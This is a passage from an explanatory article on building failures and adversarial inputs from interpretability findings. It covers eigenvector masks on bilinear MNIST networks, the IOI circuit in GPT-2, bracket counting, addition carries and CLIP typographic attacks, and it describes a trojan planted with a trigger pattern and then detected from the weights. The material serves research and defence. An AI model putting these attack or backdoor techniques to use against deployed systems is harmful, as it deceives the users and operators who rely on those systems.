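If a is a unit's row of W and b is its row of V, the unit's output is (aᵀx)(bᵀx), which equals xᵀ(abᵀ)x. For each pair of inputs, the matrix abᵀ has an entry that is the weight on their product.

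People seldom want the output of a single unit. The classifier's score for "3", for instance, is a weighted sum over all the units, and those weights form a direction u in the layer's output space. Adding up the units' matrices with the same weights gives one matrix for the whole score:

score = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ uₖ aₖbₖᵀ

Only the symmetric part of Q affects the score. The entry in row i and column j and the entry in row j and column i both multiply the same product, xᵢxⱼ, so replacing each with their average leaves the score unchanged for every input. This removes an antisymmetric matrix A (Aᵀ = −A), for which xᵀAx is always zero. The symmetric version of Q is called the interaction matrix.

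Symmetric matrices are convenient because of the spectral theorem, by which any real symmetric matrix splits into

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are the eigenvectors. Each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues, which are ordinary real numbers. Putting this into the score gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢᵀx)²

If x is an image, each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern of the same shape, and vᵢᵀx measures how much the image overlaps with it. The layer's score for "3" is the sum of the squared overlaps, each weighted by its eigenvalue, so a pattern raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. This sum is exactly equivalent to the layer if every eigenvector is included.

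A layer that multiplies two inputs shows what the rewriting does to a simple computation. The score x₁x₂ has an interaction matrix with ½ in both off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum of squares is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A layer that checks whether two things are both present appears as a pair of opposed patterns, and each is hard to interpret without the other.

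The squares also make the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary. Replacing v with −v changes vᵀx to −vᵀx, which has the same square, so the software that computes the eigenvectors may return either one. Pearce and colleagues draw an eigenvector's positive regions in blue and its negative regions in red, and swapping the colours would describe the same computation. An image gives a large square if it covers mostly the blue regions or mostly the red ones. If it covers both, their contributions to vᵀx cancel.

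### Patterns for handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each network has a linear map from the pixels to a shorter list of numbers, one bilinear layer, and a linear map from that layer to ten scores, one for each digit. Each digit therefore has its own direction u, interaction matrix and eigenvectors, and the first linear map makes it possible to display the eigenvectors as images.

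The interaction matrices are close to low-rank, so a few eigenvectors account for nearly all of each matrix. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter. The first two positive eigenvectors show the 5's horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two show its bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but among other things they respond to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a flat stroke. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the eigenvectors work more like edge detectors. For example, one of the eigenvectors for trousers detects the gap between the legs.

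An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), measured how much of the network these few patterns capture. Keeping only the ten largest eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The patterns are also fairly stable. In the later paper, the top eigenvectors from training runs with different random starting weights had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size of the network.

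The low rank comes partly from training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues towards zero. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that adding more random noise to the training images also lowers the rank, but the measurements in their appendix show that it raises the number of important eigenvectors. They consistently report that noise makes the patterns cleaner and more like digits. Without noise, the eigenvectors put large values on pixels near the border of the image, which handwriting seldom reaches.

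Reading the patterns one at a time can still mislead. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for 1 are all 4s. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this to be harmless, because the top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image and should cancel the effect on a 4. If they are right, a 4 with a very faint crossbar should score higher as a 1, which is a predicted failure that anyone could draw by hand.

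Some of these predictions are not of failures. The top negative eigenvector for 4 shows a stroke that would most likely turn the 4 into a 9 if added to the image. Adding it should change the network's answer, but a competent judge should change their answer too.

### Masks that excite one eigenvector

The simplest way for an attacker to make the network classify other digits as 3 is to add the top eigenvector for 3 to every image, but this has two problems. The eigenvector looks like a 3, so adding it more or less draws a 3 on top of the other digit, and the judge might agree with the network. The method is also inefficient because eigenvectors for different digits, unlike those for the same digit, need not be perpendicular. A pattern for 3 may well share curves with a pattern for 8, and then adding it raises the score for 8 too.

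Pearce and colleagues dealt with the overlap by using dual vectors. They collected a set of eigenvectors (the top ten positive ones) as the rows of a matrix V and computed its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that aren't square. This gives one mask mᵢ for each eigenvector, such that

vⱼᵀmᵢ = 1 if j = i, and 0 otherwise

Adding mᵢ to an image therefore changes the image's overlap with the eigenvector vᵢ but not with any other eigenvector in the set. Many masks would do this, and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

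In an example with two pixels and two classes, class A has the single eigenvector v₁ = (1, 0), class B has v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both eigenvalues are 1. For the input (1, 0), the score for A is 1² = 1 and the score for B is 0.6² = 0.36, so the network classifies the input as A.

The dual of v₂ must be perpendicular to v₁, so only its second pixel can be nonzero. It must also have an overlap of 1 with v₂, which makes it (0, 1.25). Adding a mask of length s in this direction gives the input (1, s). A's score stays at 1, while B's becomes (0.6 + 0.8s)², which exceeds 1 once s passes 0.5. Adding a mask of length s along v₂ itself raises B's score faster, to (0.6 + s)², but also raises A's to (1 + 0.6s)², so B overtakes A only once s passes 1. The dual needs half the length because it doesn't raise A's score.

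An attacker who worked on this one input could succeed with a slightly smaller change. The shortest change that makes the two scores equal is (−0.2, 0.4), with a length of about 0.45, because it lowers A a little while raising B. The dual is a mask for use on any image, so a change optimised for one particular image should be smaller.

### Which images resist

The same algebra shows where a mask will fail. Write c for an image's overlap vᵀx with the eigenvector under attack, before anyone adds the mask. Adding the mask at strength t, that is, adding t times the dual, makes the overlap c + t, and the eigenvector's term in the score grows by

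λ(c + t)² − λc² = λt(2c + t)

For positive λ and t, this is negative whenever c is below −t/2. Such an image overlaps the pattern with the opposite sign, so the mask has to cancel that overlap before it can build up a new one. Until the overlap is far enough past zero, the mask pushes the network away from the attacker's target.

| Input | Mask | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
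| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0.36 | A |
| (1, 0) | dual direction, length 0.6 | 1 | 1.17 | B |
| (1, 0) | v₂ direction, length 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.44 | A |
| (−1, 0) | none | 1 | 0.36 | A |
| (−1, 0) | dual direction, length 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 | A |

Before the attack, the network gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the same scores. Adding the mask flips the classification of the first and makes that of the second more secure. Subtracting the mask would flip the second instead, so an attacker who can check each image's overlap before choosing the sign can always avoid making the original classification more secure. An attacker who adds the same mask to every image will make some classifications more secure, unless all the images lie on the favourable side.

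Predicting which images will resist a mask is a harder test than predicting which will fail. If the mask fools the network on most images, guessing that it will work on any given one is safe and requires no interpretation of the network. Someone who thinks the network is merely fragile also has no reason to expect resistance to depend on the sign of c. A good way to run the test would be to sort the images by c before applying the mask, then check whether the resistant ones have the values of c that the formula predicts.

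The prediction is informative only if it comes from a few eigenvectors. Calculating with all of them, for all ten digits, is equivalent to running the network, so the result is bound to be right. A prediction from one eigenvector can be wrong, because the dual is only guaranteed not to activate the other eigenvectors in the set, and the mask may also activate some of the hundreds that were left out. How often the prediction is wrong would show how much of the network's behaviour that one eigenvector explains.

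Some predictions can also be made without looking at the weights. In a bilinear network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), the inputs x and −x always get the same scores, and doubling every pixel multiplies every score by four. Because both facts hold for any weights, confirming them on a trained network would not be evidence that anyone understands what it learned.

### The masks on MNIST

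Pearce and colleagues tried their masks on two kinds of network. The first had been trained with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.15) added to its input images, which tends to make a network harder to fool. They built masks for the digit 3 from its eigenvectors and compared each mask with copies whose pixels they had randomly shuffled. Averaged over the masks from the top three eigenvectors, accuracy dropped "significantly more" with the real masks than with the shuffled copies. The network also classified a larger share of images as the intended digit, so the masks were pushing its answers toward that digit as well as causing errors.

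A rearranged mask has the same length and contains the same values as the original, so the comparison shows that the arrangement of the pixels matters. But a rearranged mask is an easy baseline to beat. In a space of 784 pixels, a mask in a random direction typically overlaps with any given pattern about 1/28 as much as a perfectly aligned mask of the same length. Nearly any mask in a direction the network is sensitive to should therefore do better. A rearranged mask also looks a lot like random noise, which this network had been trained to ignore.

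A tougher baseline attack would be the average picture of a 3 minus the average picture of the other digits, which can be computed from the data without examining the weights. Another would be a single mask optimised to fool the network on many images at once. If the eigenvector masks did about as well as these baselines, analysing the weights would have saved some computing. If they did better, the analysis would have revealed something that neither baseline does.

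The second network was trained without this noise, and its eigenvectors had the large values near the border. Pearce and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, where a network learns accidental features of its training images. They restricted the mask to pixels on the outer edge that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. This mask also affected accuracy and steered the network towards the intended digit more than random masks did.

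The edge mask is the more convincing adversarial example of the two. It doesn't change the part of the image that contains the digit, so a judge has no reason to change the label. Pearce and colleagues note that they could construct it by hand from a general pattern, whereas attackers normally use optimisation. They also compare their masks to predictive but non-robust features, which other researchers have offered as a general explanation of adversarial examples.

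However, the edge mask doesn't come from the weights alone. It contains the pixels that are active in under 1% of images, and finding them requires counting pixels in the data, though not running the network. Someone who had only this count could guess that the network might behave oddly at the edges, but would need the weights to tell which edge pixels to brighten to get a 3 rather than a 7. A fair baseline for the edge mask would therefore give the attacker the same count and withhold the eigenvectors.

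### What the masks confirm

These experiments involve two different claims. The mathematical claim is that the layer's score is the sum of squares above, and that a few of the squares dominate it. The visual claim is, for example, that the top eigenvector for 3 looks like a 3, or that the second eigenvector for 5 detects a top stroke. People would normally call the visual claim an interpretation, because it describes in human terms what the network responds to.

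The masks support the mathematical claim. The score formula is a theorem and needs no support, but it was an open question whether one eigenvector among hundreds would matter enough to change the answer on real digits. The masks support the visual claim much less. Pearce and colleagues note that the mask for 3 does not resemble a 3, although the eigenvector does. In the two-pixel example, the dual (0, 1.25) lacks exactly the part that v₂ shares with v₁, and a mask for 3 presumably lacks the strokes that 3 shares with other digits in the same way. The mask would have worked just as well if the eigenvector had looked like nothing in particular, so the attack's success barely changes the odds that the visual reading is correct.

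A mask that looked like a 3 would test the visual reading better, but it would be a worse adversarial example because it might change the correct answer.

One way around this problem is to test an interpretation that identifies a small feature instead of a whole digit. If the eigenvector for trousers really detects the gap between the legs, then a dark vertical line down the middle of a plain dress should raise the score for trousers, and a judge would still see a dress. If the first two eigenvectors for 5 detect its top stroke in two particular positions, then moving the stroke slightly outside both should lower the score for 5. An experimenter could draw these pictures without a pseudoinverse and compare them with lines in other places. The edge mask comes closest to this kind of test, because Pearce and colleagues saw large border values in a picture of the eigenvector and the network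 then proved vulnerable there.

They also use eigenvectors to explain mistakes after the fact. The network classified one 2 from the test set as a 7. They found from the eigenvectors that its flat top and steep diagonal excited the top pattern for 7 more than the patterns for 2, which respond to curved strokes. This explanation is sensible, but they chose the image knowing that the network had got it wrong, so they did not predict the failure. They could test the explanation by drawing new 2s with flat tops and predicting which ones the network would classify as 7s.

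### A labelling rule known in advance

Checking an interpretation is easier when somebody knows the right answer. In February 2023 Casper published two challenges of this sort as part of his series of posts. In one, he invented a secret rule that labels each MNIST image as one of two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the labels until it was about 96% accurate on test images, and asked people to recover the rule by studying the network. (A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image.)

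Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved the challenge in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The rule labels an image "true" if it is very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's complement (the same picture with light and dark exchanged), and "false" otherwise. Their solution included interventions on the network and causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activity that should be irrelevant if an explanation is right and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

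Pearce and colleagues returned to this rule. Their method cannot handle Casper's network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The leading eigenvector was the target picture, with the 1 in one colour and its surroundings in the other. An image close to the target overlaps the first colour, an image close to the complement overlaps the second, and squaring makes both count as "true". A learned bias set the threshold.

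This is good evidence that the decomposition can recover a real computation without data. Unlike the masks, it also supports a visual reading, because the recovered picture matched the one used to define the rule. Pearce and colleagues stress that the earlier solution needed the dataset, a hint and considerable insight, but they knew the answer before they began. The rule also suits their method unusually well. One squared overlap computes almost exactly "similar to this picture or to its opposite", so a bilinear layer needs just one eigenvector for it. A rule about the number of closed loops in a digit would probably have been harder to recognise in the eigenvectors.

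Nobody built a failure in this experiment, but the set-up is well suited to it. The rule itself can act as the competent judge because it determines the correct label for every image. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the two smaller remaining eigenvectors reflect overfitting, and the negative one seems to penalise diagonal strokes. The network should therefore output "false" for images that contain strong diagonals and that the rule barely labels "true". This prediction would be easy to test.

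Casper's other challenge used a single-layer version of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It was trained to classify pairs of whole numbers according to another secret rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out the mechanism the network uses to assign labels, but they didn't find the rule, and argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted their solution with some reservations. A researcher who insisted on recovering the rule would have rejected a correct account of the network. The result is encouraging for someone looking for failures, because the network is wrong wherever its mechanism disagrees with the rule.

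### Deeper networks

All of the masks attack a network with one bilinear layer. Each added layer doubles the degree of the formula, so the scores of a three-layer network are polynomials of degree eight and no longer reduce to a sum of squared overlaps with the image. The rule that a mask backfires below −t/2 also no longer holds, because each later layer squares the output of the layer before it.

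Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried applying the decomposition repeatedly, starting from the last layer. Each eigenvector of a layer serves as the output direction for the previous layer, and has its own set of eigenvectors there. With 300 eigenvectors per direction, two layers give up to 90,000 patterns for each digit and three layers give up to 27 million. They concede that this approach is unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

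In Pearce, Dooms and Rigg's two-layer network, the last layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvector and one prominent negative eigenvector for each digit. For the digit 6, the positive one responds to sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative one responds to vague shapes that resemble a 6. They suspect that this lets the network reject shapes that only roughly look like a 6. If so, an attacker who blurred a faint 6 into an image would lower the score for 6. To raise it, the attacker would need to add the sharp lines without the vague shape.

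Depth also makes the output directions harder to choose. A shallow classifier has one for each class. In the middle of a language model, nothing indicates which directions are meaningful, so Pearce and colleagues took them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct recorded activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Those activations come from running the language model on text, so the analysis no longer relies on weights alone.

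How well it works then depends on the second network, the sparse autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues approximated each feature using only two eigenvectors and measured the correlation with the feature's true activation. When they trained the autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A low correlation might therefore be due to the autoencoder's directions rather than the weights.

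The most readable case Pearce and colleagues found in a language model, which they say they cherry-picked, is a feature that becomes active for phrases like "not good". Its interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. From the formula for x₁x₂, we would expect two nearly equal and opposite eigenvalues if the layer multiplies a negation by a sentiment. Neither the negation inputs nor the sentiment inputs activate the feature much without the other, which supports this reading. Pearce and colleagues did not look for sentences in which this multiplication gives the wrong sentiment.

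Later work has mostly extended the analysis rather than the attacks. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied a network with three bilinear layers that reads house numbers in photographs with about 85% accuracy. They decomposed all its layers jointly and could discard about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. They write that they could not simply reuse the single-layer method, so they relied on a lucky property of this network. About 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices comes from terms that multiply an input by a constant, which makes those layers nearly linear. They could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the results looked like digits.

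In their main experiments, Dooms and colleagues use these patterns to explain predictions and don't build masks from them. Building masks would be the obvious next step, but it might not work, because tracing the patterns back ignores the remaining tenth or so of the interactions. Those interactions may not matter for ordinary photographs of house numbers, but a mask is deliberately unusual and might activate exactly the ones that were ignored. If the attack did work, it would be decent evidence that the near-linear account holds beyond ordinary photographs.

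In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) devised a measure of how similar two such networks are as functions, calculated entirely from the weights. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. They tested the measure on a network with a trojan, a flaw that someone plants so that a known trigger causes a known wrong output. During training, they stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the house-number images and labelled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 to images with the diamond 96% of the time, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

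They then compared saved copies of the network from before and after the planting, and scored each measure by how sharply it separated the two groups. Comparing the copies' outputs on clean images scored 0.09, almost no separation. The new measure scored 0.24, or 0.43 when they restricted it to the weights behind the answer 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires already knowing the trigger.

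Comparing the weights therefore showed that something had changed, and in which class, without running the network on an image of a diamond. It did not identify the diamond, and it requires a copy of the network from before the planting, which a person handed a suspicious network usually won't have. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to particular components. Tracing looks feasible with a single bilinear layer, as in this experiment. Subtracting one network's interaction matrix for 9 from the other's gives another symmetric matrix, and if the method of Pearce and colleagues works here, one of its leading eigenvectors should show a diamond in the upper right corner. A researcher could then stamp that pattern on clean images and check whether the network classifies them as 9.

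Other recent work aims to extend the analysis to more networks or features. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses bilinear layers to extract quadratic features from the activations of other networks, and *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) examines whether such layers keep different behaviours separate. The field remains small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods and counts three substantive works on it, including the bilinear MLP paper.

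Most networks in use have activation functions, so the exact formula doesn't apply to them. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function for new networks that is meant to match the performance of the usual ones while keeping the readable structure in the weights. Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing network. They gradually removed the activation function from the gated units of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The converted model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change.

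That is a small drop in performance, but the converted model is a different network with different weights, and any eigenvectors describe the new weights. A failure constructed from them is a failure of the converted model, and researchers have to run the original on the same input before they can count the failure as evidence about the original.

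## Building failures from neurons and circuits in language and vision-language models

An ordinary language model has no exact formula like a bilinear layer's, so researchers usually run it on many examples of one task and look for the circuit that performs the task. If they find it, they can write down the steps the model takes from input to answer. Sharkey and colleagues mention predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs in their definition of understanding. A circuit found on one kind of sentence falls well short of that, but its steps do imply how the model will behave on inputs outside the original set.

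To build a failure, researchers look for a shortcut, a step that gives the right answer on the original examples for a reason that won't always hold. They then write inputs where that reason fails but a person would still know the answer, and compare the error rate on these inputs with the rate on ordinary ones. It also helps to include a control that changes the input about as much but in a way that shouldn't disrupt the circuit.

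### A name that occurs twice

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this with GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scores the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of these sentences.

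They traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. On the example sentence, most of the work happens in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Previous token heads and induction heads do the same job by another route. At "went", a previous token head records that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", an induction head looks for a word that followed "John" earlier, and finds "went".
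2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. (S stands for the subject, here John.) They pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to both Johns.
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Across many sentences, they give the correct name an average of 59% of their attention.

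The remaining two groups are negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to, and backup name movers, which normally do something else. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the backups took over, and the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

To check the whole circuit, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's score gap. That figure is an average over sentences, so it doesn't show that the circuit and the model make the same mistakes.

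The circuit eliminates John because his name occurs twice, without working out who is giving the drink to whom. This shortcut works on the original sentences because the giver's name always occurs twice and the recipient's only once. If Mary's name also occurred twice, the circuit should have trouble choosing between them, although a reader would not.

Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence. One of their examples begins "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." It continues with John giving a bottle of milk to someone. As a control, they used the same templates but named the giver instead of the recipient in the middle sentence.

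| Sentences | Average score gap | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The score gap is a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A gap of 3.55 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and a gap of 1.23 makes it only 3.4 times as likely. The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't cause the errors by itself. It also confirms a smaller prediction, that a third "John" wouldn't make the circuit suppress "Mary".

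The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size. If the model removed every duplicated name, it would have none left and would have to guess, so it should prefer the wrong name about half the time, but it did so less than a quarter of the time. Something in the model still favours Mary, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these sentences. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the sentences the researchers used to find the circuit.

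The error rate compares only the two names. The model gives the right name an average probability of 0.49 even on ordinary sentences, so its most likely next word may sometimes be neither name.

These results don't rule out another interpretation, that the model might compare how often the two names occur and prefer the rarer one. Mary is rarer in the ordinary sentences and in the control, while the attack makes the names equally common, so this interpretation predicts the same pattern of errors. A text that mentions Mary twice and John three times would distinguish the two interpretations. If the heads only register whether a name has occurred before, the model should still struggle, but if it compares counts, it should clearly prefer Mary.

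Wang and colleagues did not run a baseline attack, and they concede that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The attack also provides little evidence about which heads produce the behavior. It supports the claim that the model relies on duplicates, which someone could have made after trying out sentences for a few hours.

### Counting brackets by averaging

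The steps of the circuit in GPT-2 small involve whole attention heads, each of which may do several things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to get a finer description by training networks that are easier to analyze. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

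For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model with the same prediction error.

One of the tasks is to finish a Python list. A flat list should end with one closing square bracket, and a list inside another list should end with two. According to Gao and colleagues, the model decides between them as follows:

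1. A detector becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far. Normally a head gives some tokens more weight than others, but here it compares every token with a query close to zero, so they all get about the same weight.
3. A second head applies a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

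The shortcut is to use an average where the task needs a count. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. (These figures are invented.) The average is then the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
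| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues worked out both kinds of failure from the circuit and then found them. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model predicted two closing brackets, and when they made a nested list very long, it predicted one. The long-list failure, which they call "context dilution", occurred in the complete model as well as in the pruned circuit. The errors also tracked the activity of the internal channel that carries the average. This connects the errors to the proposed mechanism, so it is better evidence than the errors alone.

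They report that dilution also fooled dense models of similar capability, and conclude that the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of sparse models. This is encouraging for learning about ordinary models from sparse ones, but it makes it unclear how well the attack tests the circuit itself. The dense models may also average over brackets, or small models may lose track of long lists whatever their mechanism. The blue-water attack on scene classifiers raised the same difficulty, since it worked on networks without the neuron that suggested it.

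Their main text doesn't include a baseline attack, and long inputs are among the first things someone without the circuit would try. But the circuit leads to more specific predictions than "long lists are hard". Lengthening a flat list should do no harm, because the average only moves further below the threshold. Adding stray brackets to a long nested list should correct the answer. In the invented example, two stray brackets in a two-token comment would raise the average from 2/20 to 4/22, or 0.18, and the model would be right again. A model that simply did worse on long inputs would probably get worse with a distracting comment, so this would be a good test of the dense models too.

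Another circuit in the same work closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer records where an opening quotation mark occurs and its type, and a later attention head finds that token and copies the type. This description gives no reason for the head to prefer the more recent of two opening marks. A line that opens a single-quoted string and later a double-quoted one should therefore give the head mixed information, unless some other part of the network corrects for it. Gao and colleagues limit their confidence in this mechanism to their own set of task examples, and an input with two strings would test it just outside that set.

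These circuits are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple. They spent about a day's work on each. They had hoped people might eventually read such circuits from the weights without task data, but they think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability.

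### Sums with long carries

Addition suits this kind of test because anyone can check the answers and work out by hand where a proposed algorithm goes wrong. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must produce the thousands digit before the hundreds digit, even though carries move from right to left.

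They concluded that the network calculates each middle digit of the answer from three columns:

- In the digit's own column, it adds the two digits and ignores any carry.
- In the next column to the right, it checks whether the digits add up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9.
- In the column after that, it checks only whether they add up to 10 or more.

It adds a carry to a column if the column to its right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. For 45 + 55, the hundreds column is empty, the tens sum to 9 and the units sum to 10, so the hundreds digit is correctly 1.

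For 445 + 555, the thousands column is empty, and the hundreds and tens digits each sum to 9. The carry starts in the units, one column beyond those the rule uses, so the thousands digit comes out as 0. The other digits are correctly 0, so the algorithm, followed literally, gives 0 instead of 1,000.

These failures should be rare. In sums of random numbers, the digits in a column add up to 9 10% of the time, and the units digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time. This error in the thousands digit should therefore affect 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 of random sums, or about 1 in 220. A network could fail on all of these and still look accurate on an ordinary test set.

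Quirke and Barez write that analysis predicted the rare failure and experiments then confirmed it, but it is doubtful that they predicted it from the reverse-engineered network. In the order they present their work, the prediction came from a general account of what any addition algorithm must do, which identified long chains of carries as the hardest case. They used that account to sort training questions and saw that the network had trouble with such chains. The three-column algorithm comes later in the paper, where they use it to explain the trouble they had already observed.

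They ran no baseline attack, and a person who knows how column addition works might well try 999 + 1 first. The main text also gives no error rate, which would be more direct evidence of the failure than the losses it reports. They describe the loss on long carry chains as high and show that it fluctuates during training, but their table of final losses gives a lower loss for the broad category that includes these chains (under 0.001) than for sums with no carries (0.021). They warn that these figures are not very informative, because the categories differ greatly in frequency and they added extra rare cases to the training data.

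A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), helps separate the general prediction from the specific one. It describes 46 small models trained on data enriched with difficult cases. Of these, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on problems of up to 13 digits, using exact algorithms that also work from left to right, tracking uncertain carries and resolving them as they go.

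Quirke and Barez blamed the failure on their network's left-to-right algorithm, but networks that work in that direction evidently don't have to fail. Their network fails because it considers only three columns, a limit that nobody could infer from the rules of addition. One could test this explanation by comparing carry chains that fit within three columns with chains that are one column longer, and checking whether the wrong answers have the exact digits that the algorithm implies. When Quirke and Barez retrained the network from a different random start with a slightly different answer format, it had the same weakness.

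### Words written on objects

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user can compare it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the closest caption.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to the same subject in many forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the comic-book character Spider-Man and a picture of the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. They hypothesized that if writing can activate the same neuron as an object, then writing on something else should make CLIP misclassify it. They tested this by sticking handwritten labels on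 everyday items, which often changed the classification.

They called these typographic attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, printing the text eight times at fixed positions on each. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the top class to the target. Without added text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. On one photograph of a chihuahua, its confidence in the label "pizza" rose to 83.7% when the word "pizza" was written across the image.

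For some targets, they found the words by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. For others, they searched ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked as attacks, without looking at the neurons.

| Target class | Text added | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | search | 62.2% |
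| Siamese cat | "meow" | neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | neurons | 36.4% |

The search is close to a baseline attack, but the two methods had different targets, so the success rates don't show which is better. Writing "piggy bank" on the same photographs would be a fairer comparison for the dollar signs.

The general idea of the attack didn't require studying the neurons either, because anyone who knows that a classifier reads text can try writing the wrong name on an object. The article's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. He suggested typographic attacks once the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images.

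The neurons were more useful for choosing text that isn't the name of the target. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the work, dollar signs change the classification of a dog to "piggy bank", which few people would expect. With a thousand classes, arbitrary text would hardly ever produce "piggy bank" by accident, so the 36.4% success rate is strong evidence that the network links dollar signs with piggy banks. It is weaker evidence that the link depends on the neuron used to choose the text. Ablating that neuron and repeating the attack would help to settle this, although other neurons might compensate.

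Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) later improved the controls with SCAM, a benchmark of real-world typographic attacks that includes cleaned versions of the images and versions with digitally simulated text. Comparing an attacked image with its cleaned version separates the effect of the writing from that of an awkward photograph. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) presents a defence that targets the mechanism and requires no retraining. It improved robustness by up to 19.6% on a typographic version of a 100-class ImageNet set while keeping accuracy high on images without attacks.

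### Failures from the second-order effects of neurons

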